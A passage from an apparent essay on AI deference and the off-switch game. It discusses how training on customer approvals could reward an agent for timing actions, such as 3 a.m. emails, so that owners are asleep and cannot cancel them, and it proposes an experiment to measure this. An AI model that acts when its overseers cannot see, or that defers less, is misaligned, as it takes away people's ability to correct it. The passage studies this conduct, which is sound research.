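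So the reply largely holds for explicit requests from a source the system can check. Most of these models stop nearly every time, whether or not stopping would be the better choice in an off-switch game. However, *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction. Developers may therefore have commercial reasons to train for less deference.

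Timing is harder to fix by training, because all of these experiments deliver the request to the model. Training on similar examples rewards a system for obeying the objections it receives, but gives no feedback on actions that nobody saw. If a company also trains an agent on its customers' approvals and cancellations, the emails it sends at 3 a.m. will seem the most successful, because customers are asleep and don't cancel them.

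A general habit of deferring might carry over to such cases. For example, an agent could hold a doubtful email until morning because it has learned that owners like to see such emails first. None of these studies tests this, but researchers could do so with a simulated owner who keeps regular hours. They could give an agent the same doubtful emails at 7 p.m. and at 3 a.m., let it choose when to send them, and count how many it sent while the owner was asleep.
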